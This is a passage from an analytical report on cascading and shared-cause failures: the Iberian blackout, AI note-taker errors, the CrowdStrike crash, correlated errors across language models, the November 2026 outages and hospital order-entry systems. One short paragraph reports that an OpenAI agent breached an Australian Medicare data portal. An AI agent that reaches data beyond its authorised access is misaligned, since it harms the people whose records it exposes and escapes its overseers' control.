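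The cascade spread through high voltage. Besides the power that runs machines, equipment on an alternating-current grid exchanges *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. To prevent damage, a *relay*, or protective switch, disconnects a plant when its voltage goes too high. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* give this sequence:

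1. Between 12:03 and 12:22 the grid went through two bouts of oscillation. Operators cut exports and reconnected lines, which calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines supply reactive power. During the swings the voltage had also dipped, so operators had switched off some *shunt reactors*, devices that absorb reactive power.
2. From 12:32:00 large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). Spanish rules had them absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they now absorbed less and the voltage climbed.
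3. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, taking 355 MW of generation with it. Those plants had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again.
4. Nineteen seconds later plants near Badajoz disconnected, and within two more seconds others followed across the south and west. This removed another 1,655 MW, and with it more of the equipment that had been holding the voltage down.
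5. At 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco were disconnected by 12:33:21, and the last link, a direct-current line to France, went at 12:33:24.

The sequence took about 90 seconds from the voltage rise, and only 27 of those seconds were after the Granada trip. Operators had to switch the shunt reactors by hand, and about 42% of the reactors' capacity was still disconnected at 12:32. The automatic defences worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. They disconnect customers when a shortage of generation lowers the grid's frequency, but this also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

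According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), this was the first blackout on continental Europe's shared grid in which generators disconnected one after another as the voltage rose. The more familiar pattern is an overload, such as the one described in ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026). In that incident, a broken wire disconnected a line, generation then fell unexpectedly, and the remaining lines became overloaded.

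The panel blamed the Iberian blackout on a combination of oscillations, weak voltage control, badly chosen relay settings and rapid changes in output, and found that no single factor would have been enough. AI did not cause the blackout, but the case shows how a well-studied system can fail in a way its defences were not built for.

The blackout also shows the weakness of a fixed *r*. On an ordinary day, one plant's disconnection rarely causes another. At 12:33, each disconnection raised the voltage at plants that were already near their limits, so *r* was far higher than any average from past outages. Perrow's classification of grids as linear also fits this case poorly, because operators correctly treated a different problem and made the voltage problem worse by doing so. High-reliability theorists can point to the failure to maintain ordinary rules. Some conventional generators supplied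 too little voltage control and faced no financial penalty, and many relays had the wrong settings. Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators* (2026) reports that ENTSO-E's chair, Damián Cortinas, described voltage control at the press briefing as "something we've been able to do for decades".

### What engineers could have foreseen

Parts of the mechanism had appeared six days before the blackout. On the evening of 22 April, the voltage in south-west Spain rose by about 20 kilovolts (kV) in under two minutes, and some users of the grid disconnected. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American electricity research institute EPRI, describes this event and concludes that rapid voltage changes were a known risk. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review. Both have an interest in how much blame falls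 on the grid operator, but the voltage readings come from the official investigations.

*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) argues that nobody could realistically have predicted the blackout's minute-by-minute path, but that its mechanism was a "gray rhino", a visible threat that people neglect. In terms of the three grades of prediction, an engineer could have named the effect but not its date.

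It would have been hard to estimate the probability of the blackout in Spain with the usual software. Routine security checks test whether the voltage on the main grid would settle within limits after a fault. Just before the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on the main grid there was 417.9 kV, below even the 420 kV limit that most of Europe uses. The dangerous voltage was probably on the other side of the transformer, where the grid operator had poor information. The official scale for grading incidents would not have given a warning either. According to a section of the final report reproduced in gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), the earlier oscillations met none of the scale's criteria, and the extreme voltage in Spain lasted 16 seconds, less than the 30-second threshold.

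Albustami and Taha built a method that calculates the voltage at each plant's relay and tested it on a simulated grid of 2,000 nodes in a similarly fragile state. It flagged 46 of 74 possible events as dangerous, including the drop in renewable output. Slower, more detailed simulations confirmed 33 of the 46, showed that 11 were false alarms, and were inconclusive on the other two. From such a warning, an operator would have learned that the grid was fragile, but not which event would bring it down. The method also needs measurements from inside the plants. With readings from the main grid alone, it could not assess 98% of the plants on four smaller test grids. Albustami and Taha also designed it after the blackout, when they knew which mechanism to look for.

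In other cases, operators ran the checks but missed a risk because their models were inaccurate. EPRI describes a 2023 blackout in Brazil that cut power to about 30 million people after a single line disconnected. The operator's models misrepresented how plants such as wind and solar farms behave, so the control room did not know that the grid was at risk.

Even the explanation of the Iberian blackout has gaps. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that it could not determine why some plants disconnected, because they had no fault records, and that the exact order of many events is uncertain. A forecasting model trained on this case will have the same gaps.

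North Macedonia also had a blackout linked to overvoltage on 18 May 2025, 20 days after the Iberian collapse. ENTSO-E (2026) found that the country had been running its grid above the 420 kV limit until all the transformers between its 400 kV and 110 kV networks disconnected. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they make it harder for forecasters to treat overvoltage as a freak event.

### Errors in AI-written notes

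In a hospital, a failure can spread through patient records. Togunwa and Platt (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, argue that AI note-takers produce data that many other programs depend on. Suppose a patient mentions black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, and the AI's draft note leaves this out. The doctor is running late and signs the note. A program that estimates bleeding risk from notes then gives the patient a low score, so nobody arranges a follow-up call. Months later, the hospital retrains the program on records that include the incomplete note.

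Researchers have observed the start of this chain. Togunwa and Platt cite cases in which AI notes described physical examinations that never happened or left out symptoms that mattered for safety. They also cite older speech-recognition software that got 7% to 10% of words wrong, and some clinically significant errors remained after the doctor's review. In another study they cite, speech-recognition error rates were twice as high for Black speakers.

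The later steps are mostly inference. Togunwa and Platt present no new data and report that few studies have examined how AI-written notes affect predictive models. They cite the Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan Medicine as a model that suffered from poor input, but acknowledge that AI note-takers did not cause its problems. Many alarms rely mainly on vital signs and laboratory results, which note-takers do not affect. The risk is greatest for programs that read the text of notes or the diagnosis codes that come from it.

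A rough calculation shows why nobody can yet quantify this effect. Suppose a hospital produces 100,000 notes a year, 2% of the drafts omit an important fact, doctors miss half of those omissions, and one in ten of the missed omissions changes a risk score enough to alter a decision. That makes 100 altered decisions a year. But all three rates are guesses, and if each could be half or twice as large, the total could be anywhere from about 12 to 800.

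Doctors' own notes contain errors too, including old text copied from earlier visits, so a fair comparison would count errors in both AI-written and doctor-written notes. It would also look at the pattern of errors, because scattered mistakes affect a risk model less than the same omission in thousands of records, or one that mainly affects patients with a particular accent. To measure the effect, a hospital could record a sample of visits with patients' consent and have experts write a reference note for each. It could then run the risk model on the AI note, the doctor's unaided note and the reference note, and count the patients who cross the alarm threshold with one note but not another.

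This chain moves much more slowly than a blackout. A nurse may ask about the symptom again the next morning, or a blood test may reveal the bleeding. The slower pace gives staff many chances to catch a single error, but it also lets the effects of a systematic error build up for months before anybody notices.

### When automatic control helps

An automatic controller can shrink or enlarge a cascade by changing *r*, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. When *r* is close to 1, a small change in it has a large effect on the expected total number of failures. If *r* is 0.90, a controller that prevents one in ten follow-on failures would lower it to 0.81 and cut the expected total from 10 to about 5. A controller that raised *r* from 0.90 to 0.95 would double the expected total to 20.

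Speed is the clearest argument for automation, because people in Spain could not decide and act within 27 seconds. Albustami and Taha calculated which fast adjustments would stop the cascades on three of their test grids. In 60 events, a relay would have reached its limit without intervention. They found a solution for 34 of these, and in simulations none of the 34 led to a disconnection within the next second. On one grid, though, six of the 14 apparent successes turned into cascades soon afterwards, and preventing those took up to twice as much reactive power. In most of the other 26 events, the voltage jumped past the limit before any device could respond, so a more intelligent controller would not have helped.

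A simple rule can provide much of the benefit without AI. In the same study, the worst events on the three grids disconnected 11, 4 and 17 plants. When each plant instead absorbed more reactive power as its own voltage rose, the numbers fell to 2, 0 and 1. To find out what an AI controller adds, a buyer should compare it with that rule rather than with manual switching.

Many controllers acting at once can overshoot. Suppose an area has 100 units too much reactive power and 50 batteries, each of which absorbs 4 units whenever the voltage is high. Together they absorb 200 units, and the voltage ends up about as far below its target as it was above. If they then switch off together, the surplus returns. Engineers can avoid this by making each response proportional to the problem and staggering the delays, but only if they know what the other devices will do.

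Power plants can act in unison even without AI. EPRI reports that when the market price of electricity turned negative, renewable plants across Spain cut their output together, which also reduced the reactive power they absorbed. If many plant owners let similar AI agents decide when to sell, those agents could react to the same price in the same second. This is a plausible inference, but nobody has measured how large the effect would be. Thapa and colleagues warn that such "synchronized automation" can let failures cascade along paths that a map of the physical connections would not show.

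AI systems can also fail in unfamiliar situations. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) recommends full automation for tasks such as balancing a grid within milliseconds, where people are too slow, and human command in unexpected crises, where conditions may differ from an AI system's training data. The paper offers an argument but no measurements, and its two recommendations conflict in a case like Spain's, which was both unfamiliar and over in seconds. In such a case, people can only exercise command beforehand, when engineers decide what the controller may do, which readings it needs and what it should do when those readings fall outside the tested range.

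A utility can test much of this before giving a controller any power. It can replay past disturbances in a simulator, including some the developers have not seen, while running many copies of the controller together and withholding some of the measurements. The simulator still has to model the right failure mechanism. Before April 2025, a controller that disconnected customers while the voltage was already too high could have passed a test that covered only overloads and low frequency.

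## Failures that come through shared software or from outside the sector

A utility can test its own controller in a simulator, but the controller runs on an operating system, a security program and often a cloud service that thousands of other organisations also use. A flaw in any of those can cause a common-mode failure. Failures can also start with AI used by a company that has nothing to do with medicine or electricity.

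### Same average, different worst day

Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1% chance that its records system fails on a given day. The expected number of failures is 100 × 0.01 = 1 a day, and this is true however the failures are related. If they are independent, the chance that exactly *k* hospitals fail on the same day is

P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100 − k)

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* hospitals out of 100. Adding up the chances from 50 to 100 gives less than 10⁻⁷⁰, so in practice half the hospitals would never fail together. But if one shared component causes every failure, all 100 go down on 1% of days, or three or four times a year.

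Most real arrangements fall between these extremes. In the middle row below, a shared component fails one day in a thousand and takes every hospital down, and each hospital has enough faults of its own to bring its total to 1% of days.

| Cause of the failures | Average number failing per day | Chance that none fail | Chance that 50 or more fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hospital's own faults | 1 | 37% | Below 10⁻⁷⁰ |
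| Mostly own faults, with a rare shared one | 1 | 40% | 0.1% |
| One shared component | 1 | 99% | 1% |

A hospital that checks its own records will find about one failure every 100 days in all three cases, so it can't tell which case it is in. Pooling the records helps, but in the middle case, a regulator with a full year of data from all 100 hospitals would still have a 69% chance of seeing no shared failure.

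The spread of the daily total depends on the correlation ρ between any two hospitals' failures. For *n* hospitals that each fail with probability *p*, the variance is

np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The middle row corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.1, but with 100 hospitals that multiplies the variance by about 11. With three hospitals, the same correlation would have little effect on the variance.

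Whether the shared component is worse depends on how the harm grows with the number of hospitals that fail at once. If a failure only delays a hospital's bills, fifty failures on one day do about as much damage as fifty spread over two months. If a failure forces ambulances to divert, neighbouring hospitals can absorb the patients from one closed emergency department but not from fifty.

Sharing software can also make each hospital safer. Suppose a large supplier's records system fails one day in 1,000, while each hospital's old system failed one day in 100. Each hospital that switches cuts its own risk by 90%, so by its own figures it is right to switch. But once all 100 hospitals in the region have switched, the whole region loses its records about once every three years. That almost never happened before, and no single hospital's risk assessment would include it.

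### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells a security program that watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, the company sent customers a small update to the program's detection rules. According to its analysis, the new rules used 21 pieces of information, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the program looked for the missing one, it read the wrong part of memory, and Windows crashed. Earlier rules of this type had accepted anything in the 21st position, so tests had not exposed the mismatch.

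CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then many computers were crashing every time they started, so they could not download the fix, and staff had to repair them one at a time. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of those running Windows. That percentage understates the disruption, because CrowdStrike's customers included a large share of hospitals, airlines and banks.

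The best measurements of the effect on hospitals come from Jeffrey Tully, Christian Dameff and colleagues at the University of California San Diego, who were already scanning American hospital networks over the internet. In a 2025 paper in *JAMA Network Open*, they reported that 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%) lost at least one service that day. They counted 1,098 interrupted services, including 239 that directly concerned patients, such as access to records or test results. Most services came back within six hours.

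These numbers could be too high, because the researchers could not check which hospitals used CrowdStrike, and part of Microsoft's cloud had a separate outage at about the same time. CrowdStrike rejected the study partly for those reasons. The numbers could also be too low, because a scan from outside misses a crashed computer at a nurses' station. The study did not measure whether patients came to harm.

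Parametrix, which models losses from cloud outages for insurers, estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Health-care companies accounted for about $1.9 billion of that, more than any other industry. Both figures come from a model rather than a count of actual losses.

A *staged deployment* would probably have prevented most of the damage. If CrowdStrike had sent the rules to 1% of its customers' computers and waited an hour, it would have seen the crashes and stopped. It already released new versions of the program gradually, but it considered rule updates too minor and too urgent to stage. They are urgent, because a detection rule is of little use if it arrives after the attack, but CrowdStrike began staging them after the incident.

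### When AI models make the same mistake

AI models can also share errors while every computer is working normally. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company resembled each other more, but larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

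Using one model to check another is a common precaution, but it works less well when the models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each get 10% of four-option questions wrong, and a doctor looks again only when they disagree. If their errors were independent and random, they would agree on a wrong answer in 10% × 10% × ⅓, or about 0.3% of cases. Now suppose that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they choose the same answer 60% of the time. The doctor would then miss errors in 10% × 50% × 60% = 3% of cases, nine times as many.

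Some of the measured agreement may be harmless. If the answer key is wrong on a question, all the good models will be marked wrong together. The models in the study are also well behind those of late 2026, and a clinical question with a patient's full record is unlike a multiple-choice test. A 2023 study by Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues is closer to medicine. It found a racial disparity in which patients several skin-disease models all misdiagnosed, and this disparity did not appear in the dermatologists' errors.

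A hospital often can't tell how much its tools have in common. Two AI note-takers with different names may use the same language model. In a 2024 survey by the US government's health-technology office, about 80% of the hospitals that used predictive AI got at least some of it from the company that supplied their electronic records. Outside medicine, the market-research firm Synergy estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google received about 63% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure. Pendleton and colleagues add that private investment in AI is concentrated in a handful of companies, and that replacing staff with AI will leave fewer people able to step in when something fails.

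These are only measures of exposure. The clearest case of one supplier's failure disrupting American medicine is the February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which did not involve an AI model. Change, which processes claims and prescriptions, disconnected its systems after criminals attacked it. Most hospitals would probably have described Change as a billing supplier, but in an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 74% reported effects on patient care and 94% reported financial effects.

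Lipskiy and Flowerday (2026) argue in *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* that when a flaw in a shared model or update affects many hospitals, each hospital sees only part of the pattern. They propose a monitoring system like the one for infectious diseases, in which a few well-equipped hospitals review cases in detail and report to the rest. Their argument is conceptual, and they examine two different kinds of failure. The widely used Epic sepsis alarm sent too many alerts and missed too many cases. A model that looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays had learned features of particular hospitals, so its accuracy varied from one to another. Hospitals that share a model may therefore not all fail together, because their patients and equipment differ, but a bad software update is more likely to have the same effect everywhere.

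### The outages of November 2026

In less than a week in November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, American air traffic control, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spy agency. United Airlines, Apple and Marriott had smaller ones. Thompson (2026), in *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once*, interviews the cybersecurity expert Nicole Perlroth and offers an explanation in which AI causes outages at organisations that may not use it at all:

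1. AI finds security flaws in old software much faster than people did. Perlroth puts the number found this year at three times that of the same period last year.
2. Attackers have the same ability. By the time a company releases a *patch*, a correction for the flaw, attackers have on average been using it for seven days.
3. Organisations therefore install patches immediately instead of following a regular schedule that leaves time for tests.
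4. Every organisation has a different mix of systems, so a patch that works elsewhere can break something.

Some evidence supports the early steps. AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites, and a startup called Calif used AI to find another in Java. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the work on PHP has led to limited outages and delays.

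A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the effect could be. If an agency installs 200 urgent patches a year and one in 1,000 takes a system down, it has an outage every five years on average. If the number of patches triples and haste doubles the risk of each, it has 1.2 outages a year. But three times as many known flaws wouldn't necessarily mean three times as many patches for any one agency. Leaving a flaw open is also dangerous, so an outage doesn't prove that the agency was wrong to hurry.

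Thompson concludes that the November trouble was "mostly the result of defensive patching". The explanations from the owners and officials support that for only one of the main outages:

| Outage | Explanation from the owner | Purpose of the change that preceded it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | A hidden defect made servers unresponsive under heavy load | Microsoft has not said |
| Air traffic control, 13 November | A flood of connection attempts destabilised ageing equipment | Replacing old network equipment |
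| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug in a hardware system on the bank's premises | The bank mentioned no change |
| Apple, 17 November | An internal update | Apple has not said |
| NSA, 17 November | The network went offline during "scheduled routine maintenance" | Patching PHP, according to the director of national intelligence |

The Microsoft outage was both a common-mode failure and a cascade. In its post-incident report, Microsoft (2026) describes a Windows defect present only in the configuration its email service used. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat program had moved onto the email servers, and North America was at its busiest. Microsoft considers this combination normal, but under these conditions the defect made the servers freeze. The system then sent their traffic to working servers around the world, which had the same defect and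 froze too. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports effects in 74 countries.

A short staged deployment would not have caught this defect, because it did no visible damage for months. Microsoft found no sign of an attack and says AI tooling did not cause the change. Grantham-Philips and colleagues point out that the company has not explained what the summer's network fix was for. Nobody outside Microsoft can therefore tell whether a security flaw, found by AI or otherwise, prompted the fix.

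The air traffic failure began with a modernisation project. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports the accounts of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its network contractor, L3Harris. The FAA traced the failure to radar equipment in Texas and a radio facility in Arkansas, where L3Harris had been installing a new router. About 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds spread instability to 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. No flights departed for more than four hours, and airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights, though not all because of the ground stop.

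L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent switch from copper wire to optical fibre made worse. The manufacturer replies that its router worked as the installer had configured it. Scripps News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told Congress his department must watch its contractors more closely. None of these accounts involves an urgent security patch.

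A bug at JPMorgan Chase caused delays for other banks' customers when they sent money to or from Chase, although those banks' own systems were working (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). JPMorgan said the bug was not a systemic problem, and the operator of Zelle, a payment service that many American banks share, said its network was fully operational.

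Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some NSA systems did "not come back up" as expected after PHP was patched. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same cause. But the NSA called the work scheduled and routine. The case is good evidence that patches for AI-found flaws can cause outages, but weaker evidence that haste caused this one.

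Officials found no link between the outages. Matishak (2026), in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, reports that the FBI's deputy director told a hearing on 18 November that there was no sign of malicious activity in any of them. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, had earlier suggested on television that AI might be responsible. He told Congress he was 98% confident that foreign hackers were not responsible.

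### Old systems, or a run of bad luck

Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, blames outages on decades of underinvestment. Companies and agencies have built up *technical debt*, the future work created by choosing quick fixes over proper repairs. They have also laid off many of the people who knew how the old systems worked. This fits the FAA well. Its equipment was ageing, and Hanson notes that a misconfigured router had caused an FAA outage in 2009, when the contractor was a predecessor of L3Harris.

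Underinvestment explains why systems are fragile but not why several failed in the same week, since they were just as old in October. The patching theory could explain the timing. The two causes can also combine, because a patch is more likely to break a system that mixes equipment from several decades, a difficulty Clayton mentioned to Congress.

The timing may be a coincidence. If newsworthy outages happen independently and average one a week, the Poisson formula gives about a 1.9% chance of four or more in a given week. That is about one such week a year. Counting all seven November outages makes the cluster look far less likely, but that count includes a sign-in problem at Marriott, and outages that small are much more common. If outages of at least that size average three a week, a week with seven or more would occur more than once a year on average.

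Nobody has published the base rate this calculation needs. Whittaker admits not knowing whether outages have become more frequent, and recalls that a Microsoft outage in September lasted longer but got much less attention. After a big outage, journalists and the public watch for the next one.

Clayton expects further disruptions from updates to AI models and computing systems (Parks, 2026, *Clayton says public should expect tech disruptions amid upgrades but remain ‘resilient’*). Former security officials give a similar warning about the pressure to fix flaws quickly (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). Both warnings describe an effect and its mechanism, but not how often it occurs. To estimate that rate, organisations would have to record every patch, how long they tested it and whether a system failed within, say,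 two days. They could then compare urgent patches with routine ones. Mullin wants companies to notify customers before large upgrades, and those notices would provide part of the record.

### Data centres that leave the grid together

AI also affects the power grid through the electricity it uses. Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres, and on 10 July 2024 a fault on a transmission line there led about 60 of them to disconnect from the grid at almost the same time. A review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, found that automatic equipment had kept trying to reconnect the faulty line, which made the voltage dip six times in 82 seconds. Many data centres had backup systems that switched them to their own power after three dips within a minute and kept them on it until someone reconnected them by hand.

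The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Frequency and voltage rose because generation suddenly exceeded demand, and operators took equipment that was holding the voltage up out of service. There was no blackout, but grid companies have much less experience with suddenly losing a big customer than with losing a big power station, which they have long planned for.

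Each data centre's setting was sensible for protecting its own computers, but it was dangerous for so many on the same part of the grid to use similar settings. This was another common-mode failure. AI was only part of these data centres' load in 2024, alongside all kinds of other internet business, but its growth since then increases the amount of demand that could disconnect at once. Engineers can estimate that amount in advance only if the data centres disclose their settings.

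### An AI agent in a health portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that acts on its own to complete a task, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

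The portal's managers could have reviewed every AI tool they had bought without finding this risk, because the agent belonged to somebody else. A grid company that reviewed only its own tools would likewise miss the backup settings of nearby data centres. A hospital that has no AI would have nothing to review, but it may still have to decide urgently whether to install a patch for a flaw that AI found. A hospital can find more of these risks by starting with its essential services, identifying what each depends on, and testing how long its staff could manage if that failed.

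## What happened when hospitals introduced earlier computer systems

Hospitals introduced complex software long before they bought AI, and researchers have had more than twenty years to measure its effects. These effects are especially well documented for the systems that replaced doctors' handwritten orders and the programs that mark suspicious spots on mammograms.

With *computerised order entry*, a doctor types an order for a drug, test or treatment instead of writing it on a chart. A pharmacist can misread a handwritten order, and a doctor in a hurry can leave out the dose. Bates, a Harvard physician who studied drug errors, cites two studies in which about half of the errors happened when the doctor ordered the drug. A typed order is legible, and the program can reject an order that has no dose. Many systems add *decision support*, such as a warning that a dose is too high or that the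 patient is allergic to the drug.

Expectations for order entry were high. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 Americans a year. The Leapfrog Group, which represents large employers that pay for health insurance, pressed hospitals to install order entry, and some published studies reported that it cut medication errors by about 80%.

### Three children's hospitals

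Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh switched every ward to computerized order entry over six days in October 2002. Its intensive-care doctors expected deaths to fall. *Unexpected Increased Mortality* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) is a retrospective study of children who had arrived from other hospitals, many of whom needed treatment within minutes. Of the 548 children who came after the change, 36 died, compared with about 15 expected at the earlier death rate.

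Seattle Children's Hospital introduced computerized order entry in 2003. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) found no rise in deaths in the hospital's intensive-care unit. Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford introduced order entry in 2007, and *Decrease in hospital-wide mortality rate* (Longhurst and colleagues, 2010) found that deaths fell there.

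| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients studied | 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals | 2,533 intensive-care admissions | 97,495 discharges from the whole hospital |
| Months compared | 13 before, 5 after | 13 before, 13 after | 82 before, 18 after |
| Death rate before | 2.80% | 4.22% | 1.01% |
| Death rate after | 6.57% | 3.46% | 0.72% |
| Result after adjustment (95% interval) | Odds of death 3.28 times as high (1.94 to 5.55) | No significant change | Death rate 20% lower (0.8% to 40%) |

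Each study compared a hospital with its own past, so the effect of order entry is hard to separate from anything else that changed at the same time. In Pittsburgh, the season could have affected the result, because the five months after the hospital introduced order entry ran from autumn to the end of winter. The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006) reports that mortality was still higher than in the same five months a year earlier.

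In the university's announcement, Friedman (2010) quotes Longhurst as saying that Stanford's hospital was also adjusting intensive-care staffing and setting up rapid response teams, which rush to patients who suddenly get worse. Longhurst called the result a correlation. The study's estimate of 36 fewer deaths is also imprecise. It corresponds to the 20% fall, so the interval runs from about one death avoided to about 72.

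Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, call the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies "almost non-comparable", partly because their designs differ. The studies are most comparable for transferred children. Seattle's unit had only 284 of them, and its percentages imply 12 deaths among 125 before order entry and 10 among 159 after it. Those counts give an odds ratio of about 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 1.5). The Seattle data therefore can't show that order entry saved transferred children, but they rule out a tripling of the odds of death like the one in Pittsburgh.

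The researchers' roles may matter too. Del Beccaro and Longhurst were the senior doctors in charge of computing at their hospitals, whereas Han's team had to use a system that others had installed. *The introduction of computerized physician order entry and change management* (Upperman, Staley and Friend, 2005), published in the same journal one month before Han and colleagues' paper, described the Pittsburgh project as a success and reported fewer injuries from drugs. Both findings could be right, since a count of drug injuries does not include a child who died because the drug came too late.

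Two later studies of critically ill patients, *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system* and *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients in an academic emergency department*, found no change in mortality. Large effects on mortality in either direction seem to be uncommon.

### The same product with different settings

All three children's hospitals bought their software from Cerner. The Health Care Blog's *It's not how big your cross is, it's where you put it* (2006) reports that Pittsburgh and Seattle both used its PowerChart product. Stanford started from Cerner's system too, but Longhurst told Healthcare Innovation, in *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013), that the hospital had customised it "a tremendous amount".

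Two hospitals with the same product have different systems, because each chooses tens of thousands of settings. One of the most important choices concerns *order sets*, ready-made lists of orders for a common situation, which a doctor can approve together instead of typing each one. Pittsburgh's order sets for critical care weren't ready on the first day, whereas Seattle's intensive-care staff had helped to design and build theirs.

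A separate study tested order-entry systems at 62 American hospitals with simulated orders. The systems caught only about half of the orders that would have killed a real patient. Today's Hospitalist's *Finally, some good news about CPOE* (2010) reports that the six best hospitals used six different suppliers, and that some of those suppliers also served hospitals among the worst. A forecaster who knew only which product a hospital had bought could not have predicted whether deaths would rise or fall. Longhurst's conclusion that the software was not the problem goes too far, because buyers would have less to fix in a better product.

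### What slowed treatment in Pittsburgh

Before the change, a doctor in Pittsburgh could write orders while the child was still on the way, and a nurse could take drugs from a dispensing machine near the bed. Accounts from the hospital's doctors describe a longer sequence afterwards:

1. Staff had to wait until the child had arrived and the hospital had registered them before they could enter any orders.
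2. The doctor then went through a series of screens. Carcillo told Relias Media, in *Study*, that a child coming into intensive care might need 10 to 20 clicks. According to Carr and First (2014), in *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality*, an order that had taken seconds to write now took several minutes.
3. A nurse had to activate the order on the computer.
4. A pharmacist reviewed it. While the pharmacist had the record open, the doctor could not add another order.
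5. The drug came from the central pharmacy, because the hospital had stopped keeping such drugs near the bedside.

Suppose a child in shock needs six drugs. If each order takes ten seconds to write by hand, the doctor finishes in one minute. Entering them on a computer at two minutes each takes twelve minutes, and the nurse and the pharmacist still have to process the last order after that. While entering orders, the doctor is looking at a screen instead of the child, and in practice the screen sometimes froze.

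Several of these steps were hospital policy rather than software. *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, 2006) lists five changes that Pittsburgh made together, including the order-entry program and the move to a central pharmacy. The mortality figures can't show how many deaths would have occurred if the hospital had installed the program without moving the drugs.

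Longhurst says that the extra deaths all came in the first three months, and that the hospital later reversed the rise. If so, the rise may have happened partly because staff were still learning the system. Some critics thought five months was too short to judge the system. It is too short to predict the death rate in the third year, but a hospital deciding how to introduce a system most needs to know about the first three months.

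### What the later hospitals changed

Before launching their own system in Seattle, Del Beccaro and colleagues discussed Pittsburgh's problems in detail with Pittsburgh's leaders, without waiting for the 2005 paper. They prepared order sets that made ordering faster, kept a way to get emergency drugs without the computer, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face.

Stanford planned for 18 months. Before the launch, its staff ran the new system alongside the paper one to test it with real patients as well as scripted cases. They could not register critically ill premature babies fast enough, so they kept those babies' orders on paper for six months. They also switched off many of the supplier's warnings. Doctors saw alerts about doses, the main source of drug harm in children, while alerts about drug interactions went to the pharmacists. Because of what had happened in Pittsburgh,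 the hospital included its death rate among the 32 indicators it reported to its board.

Hospitals usually bought order entry to prevent harm from drugs, but Stanford's rate of such harm, which was already low, did not change significantly. Urgent drugs did reach patients about 20% sooner, and Longhurst suspects that this explains part of the fall in deaths. Changes in the time from order to treatment may therefore have reduced deaths at Stanford and increased them at Pittsburgh. A 2002 study at Ohio State University had found that order entry made treatment faster. Anyone who applied that result to Pittsburgh the same year would have been right that order entry would affect the time to treatment, but wrong to expect faster treatment.

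### Fewer errors, but different ones

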